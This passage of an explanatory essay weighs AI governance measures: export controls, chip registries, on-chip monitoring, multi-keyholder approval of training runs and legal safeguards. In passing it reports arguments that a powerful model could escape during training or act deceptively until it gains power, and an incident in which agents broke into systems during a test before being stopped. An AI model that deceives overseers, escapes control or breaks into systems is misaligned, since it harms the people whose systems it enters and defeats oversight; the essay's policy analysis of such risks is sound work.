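The November 2026 export rule fits all three descriptions to some extent. It applies without evidence of a planned attack, it restricts data-centre companies as well as the Chinese developers it targets, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it without waiting for Congress to extend its powers. But countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest.

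Legislators can narrow a broad restriction, as they did with an American law on bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't think estimates of AI risk can settle the matter, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model to base them on. For example, a restriction that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage is worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.1%. If forecasters' estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, officials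 can't use this calculation to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecasters are right. Funding defensive software meets this standard more easily than limiting everyone's chips.

But narrow aims don't always have an end point either. Cyberattacks will never stop, so a government could use them to justify restrictions indefinitely. Some broad aims can have clear tests, such as a published security standard, though a test for whether researchers have solved alignment would be much harder to write.

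### When a visible harm comes too late

Supporters of broader aims reply that some harms are permanent. A company can rebuild its network after a cyberattack, but Hastings-Woodhouse argues that people could not regain control of AI systems more powerful than themselves. She adds that a powerful enough model could escape during training. Governments that waited for a specific harm might then be unable to act.

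Narayanan and Kapoor expect warning signs to come first. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take this too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its developer would then shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations will give AI systems important work only after the systems have done less important work reliably. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

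The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. People found out what the agents were doing and stopped them, which fits the prediction that smaller failures will provide warnings. But the agents broke in during a test, without first proving themselves in less important work, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble.

The danger of permanent harm is a reason to act early on AI systems that could plausibly cause it, but it does not justify monitoring a small model that a university trains to identify plant diseases. The argument for acting early therefore depends on whether governments can limit their controls to the systems that could cause such harm.

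### Would the safeguards work?

One way to do this is to cover only large clusters. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry could therefore leave out almost every computer that people own. Early in 2024, renting enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $100 million, which no ordinary consumer or university laboratory could afford.

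This safeguard works well for overseeing frontier AI, but a government that wanted to keep AI below a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering its threshold. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100 chips would already apply to clusters that a small company could afford.

Governments can also limit what they record. Bernabei and colleagues propose that monitoring software on AI chips should never collect a model's training data. It might report only whether a training run had exceeded a threshold, or save occasional snapshots of the model's weights. The threshold report would reveal very little, but the snapshots would need strong protection, because anyone who stole a complete set of weights could run the model.

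A government may later want to use such technology for other purposes. In 2016 the FBI insisted that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple challenged the demand in court. Before the hearing, the FBI paid a private contractor to break into the phone, so the court never decided whether the government could force a company to help. Officials could make similar demands for chip records, and a promise to use the records only for AI safety would offer little protection unless the law enforced it.

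Time limits could stop temporary controls from becoming permanent. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, but regulators could still keep a rule after every review. An expiry date would be stronger because the rule would lapse unless legislators voted to renew it. However, developers might stockpile chips in anticipation.

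Several parties could also share control. Some nuclear weapons have locks that open only when more than one authorised person takes part. Similarly, AI chips could refuse to start a large training run until several keyholders, such as regulators and independent auditors, had approved it. Suppose that each keyholder makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent:

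| Who has to approve | Chance of blocking a harmless run | Chance of approving a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| All five keyholders | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If all five keyholders have to agree, dangerous runs are almost never approved, but a single keyholder can block any project for selfish or political reasons. A majority rule prevents that, although three keyholders from the same political party could still favour their friends. Each keyholder also has to learn enough about the run to judge it, which makes leaks more likely. Requiring several signatures for an emergency shutdown makes it harder for a leader to turn off opponents' chips, but could delay the shutdown by hours while an unaligned system spreads.

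Legal safeguards include public consultation on new rules, appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors and public reports. Sastry and colleagues would also have regulators, not cloud companies, decide who may use large amounts of compute, because a cloud company earns more by approving more customers. For a project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts authorized by Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff could call for an emergency pause, and the project would prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

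Such procedures are most useful against ordinary abuses, such as an official giving chips to a friend's company, where a rival can sue. They are much weaker against a government that ignores the courts. The best protection then may be to avoid building the most dangerous tools, such as the ability to switch off everyone's chips remotely. A government doesn't need that ability to subsidise defensive research or reserve computing time for universities, and Sastry and colleagues would consider it only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high.
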